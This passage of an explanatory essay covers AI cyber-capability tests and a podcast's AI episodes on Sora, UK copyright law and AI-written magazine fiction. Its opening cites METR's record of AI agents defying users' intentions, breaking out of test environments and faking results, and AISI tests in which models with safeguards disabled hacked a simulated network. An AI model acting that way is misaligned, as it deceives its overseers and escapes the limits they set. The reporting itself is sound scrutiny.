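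In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators later called the attack "a major warning shot", and possibly the last one. OpenAI used the same phrase, but the investigator isn't selling the model. METR does have a cause to promote. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, and wants outside experts to have much broader access when they investigate the worst ones.

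In December AISI published a more direct test of OpenAI's newer models' abilities. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July attack, never did. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing.

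The test conditions favored the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as they are for the public. A customer could not simply repeat the attack. But OpenAI's agents also had reduced safeguards in July, so in that respect the test was closer to the accident than to public use.

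The result supports OpenAI's August warning about Astra, even though the warning also served the company's interests. It supports the July adjectives much less, because AISI did not test the internal research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and Sol failed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, another outside evaluation, by Irregular, also found a large improvement over Sol. Astra's success rate on the hard challenges was 39 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

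Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the AISI result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

Attacks outside the laboratory had changed less dramatically. In September Alexander Martin reported that nobody had observed a rise in cyberattacks to match the record number of security fixes that software makers were issuing. Two months later, in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), he reported that the agency had seen a marked increase in AI-driven attacks since September. Attackers were using AI agents to work faster and more cheaply, but the agency said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were "new or novel".

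## AI on The Rest Is Entertainment

On Hyde's podcast with Richard Osman, discussions of AI are mainly about work. The hosts discuss whether AI will replace the people who make films, adverts and magazine stories, and whether its developers should pay for the books and pictures it learns from. The podcast usually releases two episodes a week, one on the news and one answering listeners' questions. At least six episodes between February 2024 and July 2026 discussed AI or had it in the title. The producers' short descriptions of these episodes list the subjects and often include a question, but they don't give either host's answer, so they reveal little about what Hyde or Osman thinks.

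### Sora and Hollywood

In February 2024 OpenAI previewed Sora, a model that turns written instructions into short videos. According to the description of the iHeartPodcasts episode *Confronting Sora*, the American film-maker Tyler Perry paused an expansion of his Atlanta studio because he expected Sora to eliminate jobs in the industry. Hyde and Osman discussed the subject on 27 February in *Has AI come for Hollywood?* (2024), an episode of The Rest Is Entertainment. They asked what was coming and how soon. The 44-minute episode also covered the media deals of the Sussexes and the Obamas.

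Perry was not selling Sora, and he changed an expensive plan because of it, so the alarm in Hollywood was more than OpenAI's publicity. His decision is good evidence that he was worried, but he had seen only a glimpse of software that was not yet on sale, so it is poor evidence that the jobs would disappear.

OpenAI later shut down Sora 2, the successor to Sora. The hosts returned to the subject in the episode *The Wild West of Noughties Reality TV*, available by April 2026. Its description calls Sora 2 the "supposed film studio killer" and raises the question of whether Hollywood can relax or the studios are simply irrelevant to Silicon Valley.

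The closure counts against anyone who predicted that this product would put the studios out of business. It is much weaker evidence about AI video in general, since a company may drop a product because it costs too much to run or because the company could earn more by using its computers for something else. In either case, a rival's software could still threaten a visual-effects artist's job. Even if the technology companies really don't care about Hollywood, they could still damage the film business without intending to.

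### The copyright dispute

The AI item in The Rest Is Entertainment's *Lisa Nandy, Tech Bros & The Sephora Crisis*, released on 17 December 2024, was about copyright and whether the creative industries would do better to keep their enemies close. Nandy, Britain's culture secretary, is in the title because she had upset the television industry by attacking its lack of creativity and diversity.

The government opened a consultation on the subject the same day. To train a model, a developer copies huge quantities of text, pictures or recordings and uses them to adjust the model's internal numbers until it can produce similar material. Copyright gives authors and artists control over copying. British law had an exception for computer analysis, but only for non-commercial research, so a company generally needed permission to train a commercial model in Britain on protected work.

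Developers wanted to use published work without negotiating with each owner. The government's preferred option largely allowed this by letting companies copy any work they could lawfully access, including for commercial training, unless the owner had expressly reserved the rights. Ministers also proposed that developers be more open about what they had used. Ministers argued that the existing law was unclear and discouraged companies from developing AI in Britain.

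Creators objected to having to opt out of something they had never agreed to. A photographer might reserve the rights on her own website but still have no control over copies of her pictures on other sites. Opting out would not remove her work from a model already trained on it. Unless developers disclosed what they had copied, she would struggle to find out whether they had respected her opt-out.

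Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, led the opposition there. In an interview with Frieze, *Why Is the UK Giving Away Copyrighted Art to Silicon Valley?*, she predicted a "feudal system" in which creators work for nothing and then "have to rent back the products generated from our own creative output". She has an obvious interest as a film-maker, but her description roughly fits a novelist who pays a monthly subscription for a writing tool trained partly on their books.

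Kidron also answered the argument that one country can't impose its own rules on a global industry. She said that companies already deal with different national laws on tax, hate speech and children's data, and that Brazil had made X follow Brazilian law. These examples mostly concern services offered to people inside the country, while a developer can do its copying abroad and sell the finished model in Britain. They therefore support putting conditions on models sold in Britain better than they support restricting training alone.

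Parliament fought over the issue in the Data (Use and Access) Bill, most of which had nothing to do with AI. Kidron wanted developers to disclose which copyright works they had used. The Lords voted for versions of her proposal several times, but the Commons, where the government had a large majority, rejected each one. The Lords eventually gave way, and the bill became law in June 2025 without her disclosure rule or the government's exception. It gave ministers nine months to publish an economic assessment of the options and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development.

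Parliament postponed the decision and left the existing copyright law in place. Kidron lost the votes, but the developers did not get what they wanted from the Act.

The Lords' Communications and Digital Committee meanwhile held an inquiry into AI and copyright. At one session, it asked witnesses from the Copyright Licensing Agency, the Design and Artists Copyright Society and Fairly Trained whether a British licensing market could benefit both rights holders and AI companies, and what that would require. Nandy gave evidence at a later session alongside the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

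Licensing lets creators deal with AI developers even if they see them as adversaries. The developer pays for permission, and an organisation acting for many creators can bargain for people who would never get a meeting with OpenAI on their own. But a company has little reason to buy a licence if it can lawfully copy the work for free, or copy it without anyone finding out. This is why creators fought so hard over the copyright exception and the disclosure rule, even though many would be happy to sell.

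The ministers' two reports were due by March 2026. Ministers could have changed their policy after those reports, so the 2025 Act alone may not reflect the position at the end of 2026.

### An advert and some short stories

Two of the question-and-answer episodes dealt with companies that had already used AI in place of people. The first, *Was Vogue Wrong to Publish a Fake Model?* (7 August 2025), was about a Guess advertisement in the American edition of Vogue that used an AI-generated model instead of a real woman. The episode's description wrongly names Gucci as the advertiser.

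The distinction between advertiser and magazine matters to the question in the title. Guess chose to use an AI-generated woman, which saved at least some of the work of a conventional shoot. Vogue sold the page and had not replaced one of its own models. It is still fair to ask what advertising Vogue should accept and how clearly readers should be told about generated images.

The second case went further, because the publisher itself used AI to produce what readers were paying for. On 30 July 2026, the hosts answered a question about AI writing in magazines in *Take A Break's AI Fake Mistake* (The Rest Is Entertainment, 2026). The background is almost certainly an article published three weeks earlier by the trade publication Press Gazette. *Take a Break fiction magazine pauses commissions and starts using AI* (Brooker, 2026) reported that Bauer Media was using AI to help write stories for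 Take a Break Fiction Feast, a £3.50 monthly short-fiction magazine for women.

On 12 June, Bauer told regular contributors that it was pausing commissions because it had received too many, and did not mention AI. On 1 July it told them that it had introduced AI tools for stories produced in house, so that its editors would have "more time to do what they do best". The July issue had 20 stories by named authors and nine by "The Fiction Feast Team". In one of the nine, a woman tries to revive her relationship by cooking a meal, which goes wrong.

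Press Gazette ran several of the team's stories through Pangram, a service that detects AI-written text, and Pangram rated all of them 100 per cent AI-generated. Bauer replied that AI had written only the first drafts of some stories, and that its staff supplied the ideas, edited the text and decided what to print. Both accounts could be true if the editors changed very little. But detectors make mistakes, and a score can't show who thought of the plot. Bauer also said that it did not use AI for journalism, which needs judgement and verification that "only people can provide".

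The writers had two different complaints. Patsy Collins, a regular contributor, said that AI draws on real writers' work "used without their consent", an objection that would apply even if the stories were excellent. Nicola Martin, another author, thought the stories were bad. She said that they had no jokes, the twists were predictable, the plots made no sense and the characters were "simply names on a page", and she was certain that readers would stop buying the magazine. Her complaint is easier to test, by showing readers the stories without bylines or by waiting for the sales figures, but a better model or a more attentive editor could resolve it.

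Copyright reform would not necessarily help either of them. Even if an AI developer had to pay Collins for training on her stories, Bauer could still buy the resulting tool and stop commissioning her. A licence fee might compensate her for past work, but it would not replace future commissions. Gabrielle Mullarkey, who had work in the July issue, was disappointed but not surprised, given the staffing pressures on companies like Bauer. Bauer was cutting jobs in its British digital business at the time, partly because Google was sending its sites fewer readers.

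### Conversation and self-interest

The podcast is a conversation, so it has to be interpreted differently from Hyde's columns. Osman can ask her what she means, or disagree. She also has less chance to revise, so a remark made halfway through a long recording may be a first thought. Either host may raise an argument only to hear the other's response, and Hyde doesn't necessarily share an opinion of Osman's just because she doesn't object to it.

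The same goes for guests. The documentary-maker Adam Curtis appeared on 18 June 2025, in *Adam Curtis on AI, the BBC and Bucks Fizz* (2025). Although AI is in the title, the description mentions only his disappointment with modern television, his use of archive film, his thoughts on modern culture and the fact that Elon Musk is among his followers.

New Art School's *Reframing Reality* (2025), a separate account of Curtis's ideas from that summer, explains at least the Bucks Fizz part, since Curtis regards the group's song "The Land of Make Believe" as a veiled critique of Thatcherism. He also traces his series *Shifty* to a dread of the future and a feeling that the people in charge "don't know what they're doing". He was talking about Britain since the late 1970s, though plenty of people feel the same way about AI companies.

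Both hosts have money at stake in the subjects they discuss. Osman is a novelist and television producer, and Hyde has written for television as well as newspapers. AI that could produce decent scripts, novels or columns cheaply would compete with them, and a law that made developers pay for training material could bring them income. They therefore stand to gain from strong copyright protection, just as OpenAI stands to gain from being free to copy. The podcast's launch publicity promoted them as "industry insiders", which was fair because they know the business from earning their living in it.

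A producer can save money with the same AI tools that lose a writer a commission, so their financial interests in AI can differ. But if Osman, who is a novelist, said that AI-written novels were hopeless, he would be judging books that compete with his own.

The podcast's backers have interests too. Sky, a broadcaster that sells its own programmes, sponsored the two 2025 episodes. By the July 2026 episode the sponsors were Octopus Energy and Lloyds, whose businesses have less to do with whether people or AI write scripts. For Hyde's new venture, Always On, Goalhanger offers advertisers the "authenticity and cultural relevance of a creator partnership". Goalhanger is selling a particular person's personality, so it benefits if audiences believe that a machine can't supply it.

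Goalhanger's launch statement for Always On does not list AI as a subject, though Hyde promises to respond to the news "in whatever format feels right". Advertisers can sponsor her writing or pay for campaigns built around her, within what Goalhanger calls clear editorial boundaries, and the statement does not exclude AI companies from doing so.
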